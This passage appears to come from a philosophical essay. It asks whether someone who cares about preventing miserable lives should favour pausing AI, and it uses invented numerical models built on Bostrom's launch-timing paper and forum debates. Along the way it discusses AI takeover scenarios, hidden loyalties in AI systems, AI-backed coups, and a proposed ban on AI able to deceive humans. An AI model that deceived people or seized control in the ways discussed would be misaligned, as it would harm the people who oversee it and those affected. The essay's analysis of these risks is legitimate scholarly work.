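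Another reader feared that a long ban would make people wary of creating new life in general, even after it ended. A classical utilitarian would regret the happy beings who then never existed. The reader conceded that an antinatalist, who opposes bringing new beings into existence, could justify a long ban much more easily. The woman could too, because she doesn't count the missing happy beings as a loss, and a society that hesitated before creating minds would probably create fewer miserable ones.

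Extra time could also help prevent seizures of power. Before an army depended on an AI system, outside experts could develop checks for hidden loyalties, and legislatures could decide who may command such a system.

All these benefits require people to use the time well. Elmore admits that we may never know more than we do now about what created minds feel. If so, a ten-year pause followed by the same decisions would mostly postpone the misery. A ban would still prevent misery while it lasted, but the case for a short pause depends on people learning or agreeing on something before it ends.

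### Human control and AI control

Better safety research would make it more likely that humans stay in control of AI. Vinding does not think this would clearly mean less suffering, because humans have serious moral failings and the competitive pressures that lead to suffering could also arise under human rule. He argues that anyone who wants to reduce suffering has to compare how much there would be with and without human control, rather than assume, as people often do, that keeping control is the good outcome.

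He cites Brian Tomasik, who also writes about reducing suffering. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would, in expectation, result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. That is almost even, but it covers only which would be worse, not how much worse. If uncontrolled AI could turn out a thousand times worse than human control, while human control could turn out only slightly worse than uncontrolled AI, human control would be much the safer choice even at 52%.

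Vinding thinks it is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and refers readers to Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, and agrees that avoiding horrific AI-controlled futures is extremely urgent. But he thinks avoiding horrific human-controlled futures is about equally urgent, and doubts that a pause is the best way to avoid both.

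Greg Colbourn challenged this claim of equal urgency in March 2025, during the written discussion in which MacAskill and Mogensen disagreed about lock-in. Colbourn favours a global moratorium on superintelligence, which he argued would protect people now alive, reduce the risk of astronomical suffering caused by AI, and leave time to prevent astronomical suffering that humans might cause, such as factory farming in space colonies. He thought Vinding had not justified treating the two dangers as equal, because a superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity and could cause suffering on a much larger scale.

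This is a good reason to fear a superintelligence more than humans who don't have one. But humans who controlled a superintelligence would also have its power, and could use it cruelly or carelessly. Colbourn's argument therefore supports a lasting ban more than it supports a pause that ends with humans safely in control of one.

Michael St Jules was not convinced that a moratorium was the best use of extra effort. He worried that a pause would give more groups time to build AGI, and that conflict between their systems could cause suffering. Colbourn answered that a proper pause would include a worldwide taboo on AGI, leaving as few people working on it as now work on eugenics. St Jules replied that other groups could still catch up on existing research and build power supplies and data centres, so more of them would be ready to compete when the pause ended.

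Colbourn did not expect a realistic pause to end without a global consensus. St Jules asked what would happen if one country opted out and others followed, and whether we should trust a global consensus to judge the risk of astronomical suffering correctly. Colbourn replied that the superpowers could enforce the pause against smaller countries. He said the consensus would be far better than the present situation, but did not claim that it would be trustworthy.

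St Jules's worry applies most strongly to a pause that stops the leading developers and lets the others catch up. Even then, more competitors would not necessarily mean more misery, because they could also restrain a single indifferent system.

The table shows how much the effect of a delay depends on whether human control or AI control would lead to more miserable lives. In this example, the chance of an AI takeover is 20% without a delay and 10% with one, and humans otherwise stay in control. All the numbers are invented, and the miserable lives are in billions.

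| Miserable lives after a takeover | Miserable lives under human control | Expected number without delay | Expected number if delay only makes a takeover less likely | Expected number if delay also cuts misery under human control by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 264 | 172 | 164.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 74.8 |
| 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 89 |
| 0 | 80 | 64 | 72 | 64.8 |

If Colbourn is right about the scale of AI-caused suffering, as in the first row, almost all the benefit comes from preventing a takeover. If the two kinds of future are about equally bad, it matters more whether people use the delay to improve the future that humans would control.

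In the last row, the AI kills everyone and creates nothing that can suffer. Delay then increases the expected number of miserable lives, because humanity is more likely to survive and have descendants, some of whom would be miserable. The woman could still support delay, since it would also prevent an expected 800 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive. If she accepts offsetting, the happiness of the other descendants might also make up for the extra misery.

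### Would a surviving humanity create much misery?

An older dispute about whether reducing extinction risk is good bears directly on the figures for human control. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that happy new lives make the world better. The woman denies this, but she can still use their estimates of how future beings would fare.

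They begin with the present, when most people seem content with their lives, but there are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every human. They report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans by about 10,000 to one, and many die painfully soon after birth. If animals count morally, miserable lives today may therefore greatly outnumber good human ones.

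To estimate the value of spreading a world like ours through space, Brauner and Grosse-Holz had to decide how much each animal should count. Their model gives a positive result if they weight animals by neuron count and a negative one if they use the square root of that count. An animal with one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts for one ten-thousandth as much on the first method and one hundredth as much on the second, so small animals with bad lives affect the total far more on the second. The woman has a similar problem when she counts miserable lives, because she has to decide whether an insect's life can be miserable at all.

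Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful about what future people will want. People may stop farming animals as they come to care about them and as meat substitutes become cheaper, although meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. Later generations will also have more power to get what they want, and seem very unlikely to value exactly the things we consider terrible. However, factory farming came about because people wanted cheap meat and didn't care enough about how they got it, not because anyone valued animal suffering.

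The two writers also consider the argument that survival keeps our options open, since wiser descendants could decide whether to settle space. They give it little weight because indifferent or malicious agents would probably control the worst futures and make worse decisions than we would. This weakens Colbourn's argument that a moratorium would leave time to prevent human-caused suffering, unless people used that time to keep such agents out of power.

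DiGiovanni replied at length from the point of view of someone who prioritizes preventing suffering. DiGiovanni points out that a person in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming came later. Digital minds could be the next case, since they are even less like us than animals are.

DiGiovanni then supposes there is a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, that people will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected result is one more Earth of wild animals. Even if humans might otherwise reduce suffering in nature, this small chance could make human survival worse for wild animals in expectation.

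But human extinction would not guarantee an empty universe, because aliens or AI might settle space instead. In DiGiovanni's analysis, someone who thinks human settlement would be bad should still want humanity to survive if settlement by others would be sufficiently worse. If there is a 25% chance that others would take our place, settlement by them would have to be more than four times as bad as human settlement. DiGiovanni tentatively guessed that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Colbourn's view was nearly the opposite, and neither had any direct evidence.

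The reply defends views on which no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering, not the procreation asymmetry as Thomas understands it. The woman can therefore resist its conclusion if she thinks enough happiness can make up for any suffering. DiGiovanni warns strongly against trying to make extinction more likely, partly because we are uncertain about ethics and should cooperate with people whose values differ from ours, and suggests working to improve future lives instead.

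St Jules reaches a similar position by starting from the asymmetry. In one forum comment he wrote that on asymmetric views human extinction is plausibly good or not very important, especially if animals count. He added that it might also be very bad on these views, but that the case for this is weaker when the loss of happy generations doesn't count. In the 2025 discussion he said it was unclear whether we should want to save other animals from extinction, since their lives may be bad on average. He also said our descendants might meet aliens and help, harm or displace them.

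A delay would also affect animals while it lasted. If advanced AI would soon make meat from cell cultures cheaper than meat from farms, every year of waiting would add billions of miserable animals. If it would instead help farmers keep more animals in worse conditions, waiting would postpone that. The woman can't ignore this question if her concern extends to any being whose life can be worse than no life.

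### Barnett's challenge and a reply from the asymmetry

Many people who want to delay AI say they are trying to protect an enormous number of future lives. Their standard argument is that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth more than faster progress, and that delaying AI would reduce the risk. In a forum post, Matthew Barnett argues that this case is not really utilitarian.

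Barnett objects that an AI takeover is unlike an asteroid that destroys all complex life, because AI systems that replaced us might build a civilisation of their own, with lives as good as ours or better. An impartial utilitarian should therefore not assume that replacement would be a disaster for the long-term future. Showing that it would be requires evidence that the AI systems would not be conscious, or that they would have worse values than humans. Barnett thinks supporters of delay rarely offer such evidence, and suspects that their real motive is a preference for the human species.

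He agrees that being killed by AI would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But he thinks their interests usually favour faster development, because AI could lead to treatments that greatly extend their lives. On his view, delay would make sense for someone who thought extinction very likely (above 50%, for example), but not for someone who put the probability below about 15%.

One commenter replied using the procreation asymmetry, arguing that people who exist now strongly prefer that humanity continue. Future AI systems have no preferences yet, and will never have any if nobody creates them, so not creating them does them no harm. The commenter compared this to a couple choosing between a baby and a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer by not existing, but the couple want a baby, and that gives them a reason to have one.

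Barnett answered that people's spending suggests they care much more about themselves and their children than about distant generations. If so, what existing people want would still favour faster AI as long as the risk was low. The commenter replied that people save little for distant generations because their savings could hardly affect whether humanity survives, and that they would vote differently if they could affect it.

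A third participant pointed out that the asymmetry does not allow us to ignore the preferences of future beings. If it did, it would be acceptable to create any amount of future suffering as long as the victims did not exist yet. Therefore, before deciding whether it would be bad for AI to replace humans, we have to ask which future would contain more frustrated preferences.

This seems right, and it leaves the woman with a different case from the one Barnett criticises. She has to compare both the effects on people now alive and the misery in each future. Barnett explicitly allows for such an argument, saying that a utilitarian could consistently support delay because misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering, provided that delay would reduce it. He complains that hardly anyone gives evidence for this, and the guesses of Tomasik, Colbourn and DiGiovanni do little to meet that complaint.

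### How a pause could backfire

Even if a well-run pause would reduce misery, governments might not run it well. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them would affect how many miserable lives there are:

- **Secret projects.** Developers could continue underground, or in countries with fewer scruples. People who ignored a ban on advanced AI would be unlikely to obey rules about the treatment of digital minds, and inspectors could not check on systems they did not know about.
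- **Military projects.** A pause might exempt national security. AI development would then move from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups. Bostrom adds that military developers might be less competent at alignment, which would also make a takeover more likely.
- **Authoritarian enforcement.** Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and keep it for other purposes.
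- **Other dangers.** The world would be exposed for longer to threats that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.
- **A sudden jump.** If computer hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended, before people had learned to live with weaker systems.

Enforcement could become more intrusive the longer a ban lasted. A reader of Elmore's post predicted that within ten years anyone with a personal computer could create a digital mind with human abilities. Preventing this would mean controlling every computer in the world, which the reader thought would require something close to a totalitarian world government. Elmore replied that we could ban things today and deal with the situation as it is, without treating such predictions as inevitable. This is a fair defence of a short pause, but it is less convincing for a ban meant to last decades,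 because Bostrom also describes a case in which a pause holds until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware.

The woman should give more weight to the risk of tyranny than someone who counts only people now alive. In the earlier example, a world government that made 10% of its subjects miserable for 10,000 years led to 125 billion miserable lives. If enforcing a pause raised the chance of such a regime by one percentage point, it would add 1.25 billion expected miserable lives, assuming the future would otherwise have contained hardly any. But a pause that prevented an AI-backed coup could reduce the expected number by as much.

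The effect of longer exposure to other dangers is harder to judge. A pandemic or nuclear war would be terrible for its victims, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that the survivors might rebuild society on a worse track. DiGiovanni agrees that the survivors' values could become less humane. But such a catastrophe could also make humanity less likely to ever acquire technology capable of causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

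Bostrom gives no probabilities for these possibilities, and several depend on how governments design the pause. He also mentions that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by persuading governments to spend more on AI safety instead.

### Delay or narrower measures

Vinding thinks work aimed directly at preventing the worst outcomes is more promising than campaigning for a pause. Examples include research on AI designs that would not cause extreme suffering even if they failed, and persuading more people to make the prevention of astronomical suffering a priority.

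*The case for suffering-focused AI governance* proposes a wider programme. Governments and companies already test AI systems, restrict some uses and cooperate across borders, mostly for security or economic reasons. The proposal is to ask whether these policies would also reduce suffering and, if not, how to change them. Researchers would choose between problems based on how much suffering is at stake, how easily people could reduce it, and how few others are working on it.

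80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* recommends research on AI consciousness, so that people take the interests of digital minds into account when making decisions with lasting effects. It also recommends improving collective decision-making and building AI systems that reflect seriously on ethics. Such systems might be less likely to cause misery even if humans lost control of them. Research on consciousness would help mainly if the people or systems in charge paid attention to the results.

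These measures have an important advantage over a pause, because a small group can begin them without the agreement of the United States and China. They are also less likely to lead to secret laboratories or a world police force. But there is little evidence yet that any of them would work, and most take time. If companies create billions of digital minds before researchers can tell whether such minds suffer, the research may come too late to protect them.

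The choice also depends on who is making it. Someone who can work on only one thing has to decide whether a year of campaigning for a pause would do more good than a year of research, which is the comparison Vinding makes. A legislator gives up very little other work by voting for a pause, and she could also vote to fund research on AI consciousness, so she mainly needs to know whether the pause would do more good than harm.

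### Policies on the pace of AI in late 2026

The public debate about slowing AI has mostly been about safety. Elmore says PauseAI US rarely discusses digital minds because it is trying to teach the public about the risks to humans. Another PauseAI supporter, whose main aim is to reduce intense suffering, thinks campaigners should talk about extinction anyway, since the public understands it better and the message is less likely to backfire.

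According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), senior staff at the largest AI companies published an open letter in July asking the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace.

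*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the most detailed plan, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He called for democratic governments to help the leading companies coordinate, and for efforts to reach agreement with authoritarian governments too. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. This might help expose hidden loyalties or unsafe systems, but it does not in itself slow AI development. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a coordinated slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

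On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would go much further. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department issued safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and describes AI development as a race the United States must win.

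The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. A system could have none of these abilities and still be able to suffer, so the woman could not rely on the ban to prevent miserable digital minds. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause on American developers could start without one. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to this. Their objection, which is close to St Jules's, is that developers in other countries could use the time to catch up.

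## Adding miserable lives to a model of when to launch, 2026

About 62 million people die each year, and delaying AI by a year would deprive some of them of the much longer lives it might have made possible. The woman therefore needs to know how much misery a delay would have to prevent to justify that loss. Bostrom supplies half of the calculation by working out what people now alive stand to gain or lose, but his models leave out everyone else.

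### Surgery or roulette

In his February 2026 paper, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

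(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Waiting is a third option, since safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom gives a formula for the delay that maximises the expected remaining years of people now alive:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

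Here p<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today, m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best. Equivalently, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r). The table applies the formula to several cases.

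| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

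Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and progress on safety is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, a launch soon becomes safe enough, and if it is very slow, more people die during the wait than the added safety saves.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people care less about years in the distant future, the best launch date is usually somewhat later. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, the best date is sooner. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself. This leads to his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing the system widely.

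### Nothing worse than death

In all these models, a failed launch means death, so people have only the years they lived before it. Bostrom gives life a positive value both before and after a launch, so nobody's life can be worse than no life. He sets aside aliens, infinite ethics and digital minds that matter morally as "arcane" considerations, and he doesn't count anyone born later. The models therefore contain no miserable new people, whatever the AI does.

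He adds that people might rationally accept even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence, since it might not kill everyone. That is reassuring only if the survivors have tolerable lives. Some readers objected that he compares ordinary death, very long life and extinction, but omits futures in which many people live in servitude they cannot escape.

Miserable futures would matter even to someone who counts only people now alive. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and some further chance of giving them 1,400 years that are as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good. Launching then beats never launching only if that further chance is below about 39%. If the second bad outcome were death instead of misery, the limit would be 77%.

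In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly only their wellbeing. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but suggests that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels concern for grandparents, which favours speed. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that the analysis leaves this out. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

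Consent from the present generation would address some complaints about gambling with their lives, but not the complaints of miserable people born later, who could not have voted.

Another reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows what would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing technology to advance. He has also said that he would not argue that the paper's person-affecting stance is correct, though it may be part of a more plausible view. The woman can accept his calculation on those terms and add the future miserable lives it leaves out.

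### The missing term

The calculation below is an illustration, not part of Bostrom's paper. It keeps his figures of 40 and 1,400 years and makes five further assumptions:

- Eight billion people are alive, and each good year is worth 1 point.
- A launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and leaving nothing that can feel.
- It has a chance s of leading to M miserable lives of 50 years each, at −1 point a year. People now alive get nothing in that outcome.
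- Otherwise, people now alive get their 1,400 years.
- If nobody ever builds the AI, there are no future people.

The last assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the effect of the new term easy to see. The 20% figure is higher than many estimates of the probability of extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a median forecast of around 5%, and higher figures for wider catastrophes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic".

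If nobody launches, people now alive get 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion points. The expected value of a launch, without offsetting, is

(0.8 − s) × 8 billion × 1,400 − s × 50 × M,

or 8.96 trillion − s × (11.2 trillion + 50M). Launching and never launching are equally good when

s = (8.96 trillion − 0.32 trillion) / (11.2 trillion + 50M) = 8.64 trillion / (11.2 trillion + 50M).

Launching loses if the chance of misery is higher than s. If M is zero, s is 77%, and adding the 20% chance of extinction gives Bostrom's 97%. If M is a trillion, s falls to 8.64/61.2, or about 14%. If M is 10<sup>16</sup>, the misery would come to 500,000 trillion points, and s falls to about 1 in 58,000.

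Lowering the chance of extinction from 20% to 5% would raise the threshold for a trillion miserable lives only from 14% to 17%. The length of life matters far more. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, they would have little to gain, and a chance of misery above about 1 in 790 would make launching worse than never launching.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

A delay can be worthwhile even when launching now is better than never launching. In Bostrom's model, about 2.47% of people die during a one-year delay, and each of them misses a launch worth 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. This is an average loss of 27.7 years per person now alive. The delay also gives each person about one more year of ordinary life, so the net loss is 26.7 years each, or 213 billion points in total.

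Preventing misery has to make up for this. If the delay lowers s by some amount, it prevents that share of 50M points of misery. It also gives the surviving 97.53% of people a better chance of 1,400 years, which is worth the same share of 10.9 trillion points. The required reduction in s is therefore

213 billion / (10.9 trillion + 50M).

For a trillion miserable lives, this is 0.213/60.9, or about 0.35 percentage points. For 10<sup>16</sup>, it is about 1 in 2.3 million. These figures assume that s starts small, an assumption that barely affects how much is lost by waiting.

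| Miserable lives if things go badly (M) | Launching loses to never launching if s exceeds | A year's delay pays if it lowers s by at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 1.95 percentage points |
| 10 billion | 74% | 1.87 percentage points |
| 1 trillion | 14% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 580 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |

The first row also shows that a delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it cuts their chance of losing everything by nearly two percentage points. With a trillion miserable lives at stake, the woman could support a delay that achieved less than a fifth of that reduction.

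The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of one in 40 implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people now alive are not old, so they will die later than this rate implies. With 62 million deaths, the net loss falls from 26.7 years per person to about 7.7, and the required reduction in s for a trillion miserable lives falls from 0.35 to about 0.1 percentage points. The difference shrinks for longer delays, as the present population ages and its death rate rises.

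The best length of delay also changes. Suppose that s starts at 1% and that safety work removes 10% of both dangers each year. The value of launching after t years, per person now alive, is

(1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>(1 − 0.21e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub> − 0.01e<sup>−rt</sup> × 50M/8 billion.

The terms stand for life before the launch, life after it, and the misery of new people. The best delay is 1.1 years if there are no miserable new people, 2.7 years if there could be a trillion, 37 years if there could be 100 trillion, and 94 years if there could be 10<sup>16</sup>. After 94 years, almost everyone now alive would be dead and would have missed nearly everything AI could offer.

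The chance of misery is unlikely to fall this smoothly. Bostrom's burst of safety progress depends on researchers having a finished system to study, and studying it might also help them find out whether it can suffer. But this would do little to speed up laws that stop a government from using the system to rule permanently, and the finished system might tempt someone to seize it.

Tests might not help much either. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows a system's true risk, and each test gives a warning with a probability equal to that risk. Such tests can identify a system that is very likely to kill everyone. But if tests for misery worked the same way, a system with a 1 in 58,000 chance of causing it would almost always pass, even though that chance could be enough to reverse the woman's decision.

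Adding miserable people also weakens one of Bostrom's arguments for speed. He finds that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. In the extended model, the worst-off people are those who would live in misery after a bad launch, so giving them priority favours waiting.

### When happy lives can cancel the misery

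Thomas's rule can lead to a different conclusion. It adds up the happiness and misery of surplus people and counts the total only if it is negative. Suppose a trillion people would live after the launch unless it killed everyone. There is a 79% chance that they would be happy, at +1 a year for 50 years, and a 1% chance that they would be miserable. If nobody launches, there are still no future people.

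People now alive would gain 0.79 × 11.2 trillion − 0.32 trillion = 8.5 trillion points from a launch. The expected happiness of later people is 0.79 × 50 trillion = 39.5 trillion. If a miserable life scores −1 a year, the expected misery is 0.5 trillion, so the happiness offsets all of it and later people contribute nothing to the comparison. If it scores −100 a year, which might represent torture, the expected misery is 50 trillion, and the later people's total of −10.5 trillion outweighs the gain to people now alive.

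| Value of a miserable year | Expected misery, in trillions | Launch compared with never, without offsetting | Launch compared with never, on Thomas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | +8.0 | +8.5 |
| −50 | −25 | −16.5 | +8.5 |
| −100 | −50 | −41.5 | −2.0 |

On Thomas's rule, the misery starts to count against launching once a miserable year is more than 79 times as bad as a happy year is good. Launching becomes the worse choice when that ratio exceeds about 96, or about 17 without offsetting.

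As in the earlier examples, the relative size of the two futures matters a lot. If the happy future still holds a trillion people but the miserable one holds 10<sup>16</sup>, at −1 a year, the threshold for s is about 1 in 10,300 on Thomas's rule, compared with 1 in 58,000 without offsetting.

Thomas's rule is much more favourable to delay than these verdicts suggest. If the launch will happen either this year or next, there is no surplus, so all the later people's welfare counts. At −1 a year, each miserable life that the delay replaces with a happy one adds 100 points, 50 from avoiding the misery and 50 from the happiness. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers s by about 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.35 without offsetting. Someone who accepts the rule could have a stronger reason to delay AI than someone who rejects offsetting, even if she thinks the misery gives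 her no reason to oppose AI altogether.

### A future without AI could be miserable too

So far, nobody has lived after the present generation unless someone launched the AI. But people would go on having children without it, and some of those children would have miserable lives. Let K be the expected number of such lives, each lasting 50 years at −1 a year, and suppose at first that a successful launch would lead to none. Without offsetting, never launching now has an extra cost of 50K, and the threshold becomes

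s = (8.64 trillion + 50K) / (11.2 trillion + 50M).

| Expected miserable lives without AI (K) | Threshold for s if M is 1 trillion | Threshold for s if M is 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1 in 58,000 |
| 100 billion | 22% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 trillion | Launching always wins | 1 in 8,500 |
| 100 trillion | Launching always wins | 1% |

"Always" here covers every value of s up to 80%, the maximum given a 20% chance of extinction. For example, suppose s is 20% and M is a trillion. Launching is the worse choice if K is zero, but it becomes the better choice if the future without AI would contain more than 72 billion miserable lives. When M is very large, the answer depends almost entirely on whether K is greater than s times M, because the gains and losses of people now alive are tiny in comparison.

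The earlier example of 10<sup>16</sup> people, one in ten thousand of them miserable, gives a K of a trillion. So a future without AI can reverse the verdict just by being long, even if it is not a tyranny. But this gives the woman no general reason to launch, because a successful launch would probably lead to some miserable lives too. If it led to as many as the future without AI, it would not reduce misery.

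The calculation would still favour launching in that case but, disturbingly, it would count the danger of extinction as an advantage. Suppose that human futures with and without AI each contain a trillion miserable lives. A 20% chance of killing everyone would then prevent an expected 200 billion of them. That is worth 10 trillion points, more than the 8.64 trillion a launch offers people now alive when s is zero. Unless happy lives offset the misery, the woman needs the separate principle against killing mentioned earlier to avoid this result.

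Thomas's rule also changes the comparison with a future without AI. Suppose that, in the earlier example where a bad launch leads to lives at −100 a year, a trillion people would also live if nobody launched. If they would be happy, never launching is still better. If they would be miserable on average, launching is better once their average falls below about −0.04 a year. With happy people at +1 and miserable people at −1, about 52% of them would have to be miserable.

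### When tiny chances decide everything

One objection is that these calculations let a speculative danger override the interests of everyone now alive. Nobody can measure a 1 in 58,000 chance of a miserable future, and M could be much larger. If M is 10<sup>25</sup>, one estimate of how many minds a single star could support, the threshold falls to 1 in 58 trillion. Almost any story about mass suffering, however far-fetched, could then rule out a launch that would be very good for the people who exist.

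Supporters of reducing extinction risk have faced the same objection. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström had written that he was extremely uneasy at the thought that politicians might take such reasoning literally. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to the woman, because it relies on happy people who might never exist, but she faces a similar argument about future miserable people.

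Large numbers of miserable lives do not automatically favour delay either. If 10<sup>16</sup> such lives are at stake, a year's delay that lowers s by 1 in 2.3 million just offsets the harm of the lost years, but a delay that raises s by the same amount does twice as much harm as the lost years alone. A pause could raise s by helping to create a tyranny, as described in the previous section. Under this calculation, her decision depends on which of two tiny effects is larger, and she may not know which one is.

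She could put a limit on how bad any amount of misery can be. One of Bostrom's models of how people value their own remaining years uses a function with an upper limit. If she applied a limit of 100 trillion points to misery, the threshold for s would be about 7.8% whether there were 10<sup>16</sup> miserable lives or 10<sup>25</sup>, so tiny probabilities would no longer determine the result.

But near the limit, another 10<sup>16</sup> miserable lives would make almost no difference. That is hard to accept if each miserable person has a complaint of their own, because one person's agony is no less bad when many others are suffering too. The choice of limit also needs a justification, since a limit a thousand times higher would give a threshold of about 1 in 11,600. Bostrom has better grounds for saying that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. On the curve he treats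 as typical, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable, which lowers his 97% threshold to about 93%. But that claim is about one person's interests, so it doesn't justify caring less about each additional victim.

Partial aggregation, which Pummer uses to stop trivial benefits from adding up to outweigh a terrible life, still allows many miserable lives to outweigh the loss of a long and happy one, because a miserable life is not trivial. It would favour people now alive only if we reduced each possible victim's complaint in proportion to its probability. A 1 in 58,000 chance of 50 miserable years would then count as about seven and a half hours of misery, which is negligible beside the 1,080 years that each living person can expect to gain from a launch with a 20% risk of death.

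However, this compares risks, and if the miserable future came about, each victim would actually suffer for 50 years. Reducing their complaints in this way also conflicts with Thomas's principles, which treat a small risk to many people much like certain misery for a few. The woman would have to give up at least one of those principles, and with it his method for handling uncertainty.

She could instead ignore any probability below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, she could disregard a 1 in 58,000 chance of misery and decide based on the interests of people now alive. Most of us do something like this when we cross a road. But her answer would depend on how she describes the danger. Ten separate routes to misery might each fall below the cut-off while their combined probability exceeds it. A hundred independent decisions, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, would together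 have about a 1 in 200 chance. A sensible rule would have to apply to the whole series, but it is unclear where a series of decisions about AI begins or ends.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also makes no difference if the probability of a miserable future isn't tiny. Multiplying the three guesses earlier gave 0.1% on one set of figures and 2.7% on another. Without offsetting, and with no future people if nobody launches, a 0.1% chance makes launching worse than never launching if the miserable future would contain more than about 173 trillion lives. At 2.7%, the threshold is about 6.2 trillion. Someone may doubt the guesses, but if she accepts either probability, she can't dismiss the misery as a one-in-a-million possibility.

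Economists sometimes give less weight to events in the distant future instead, a practice that Thomas describes as popular among economists and unpopular among philosophers. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, a miserable life that began 200 years from now would count about one four-hundredth as much as one that began today. But Bostrom applies the rate to people's preferences about their own future years. Caring less about someone else's misery merely because it happens later is much harder to justify. The same rate would also shrink the benefits of a launch, since 1,400 expected years would count as about 33 and the ordinary 40 years as about 18.

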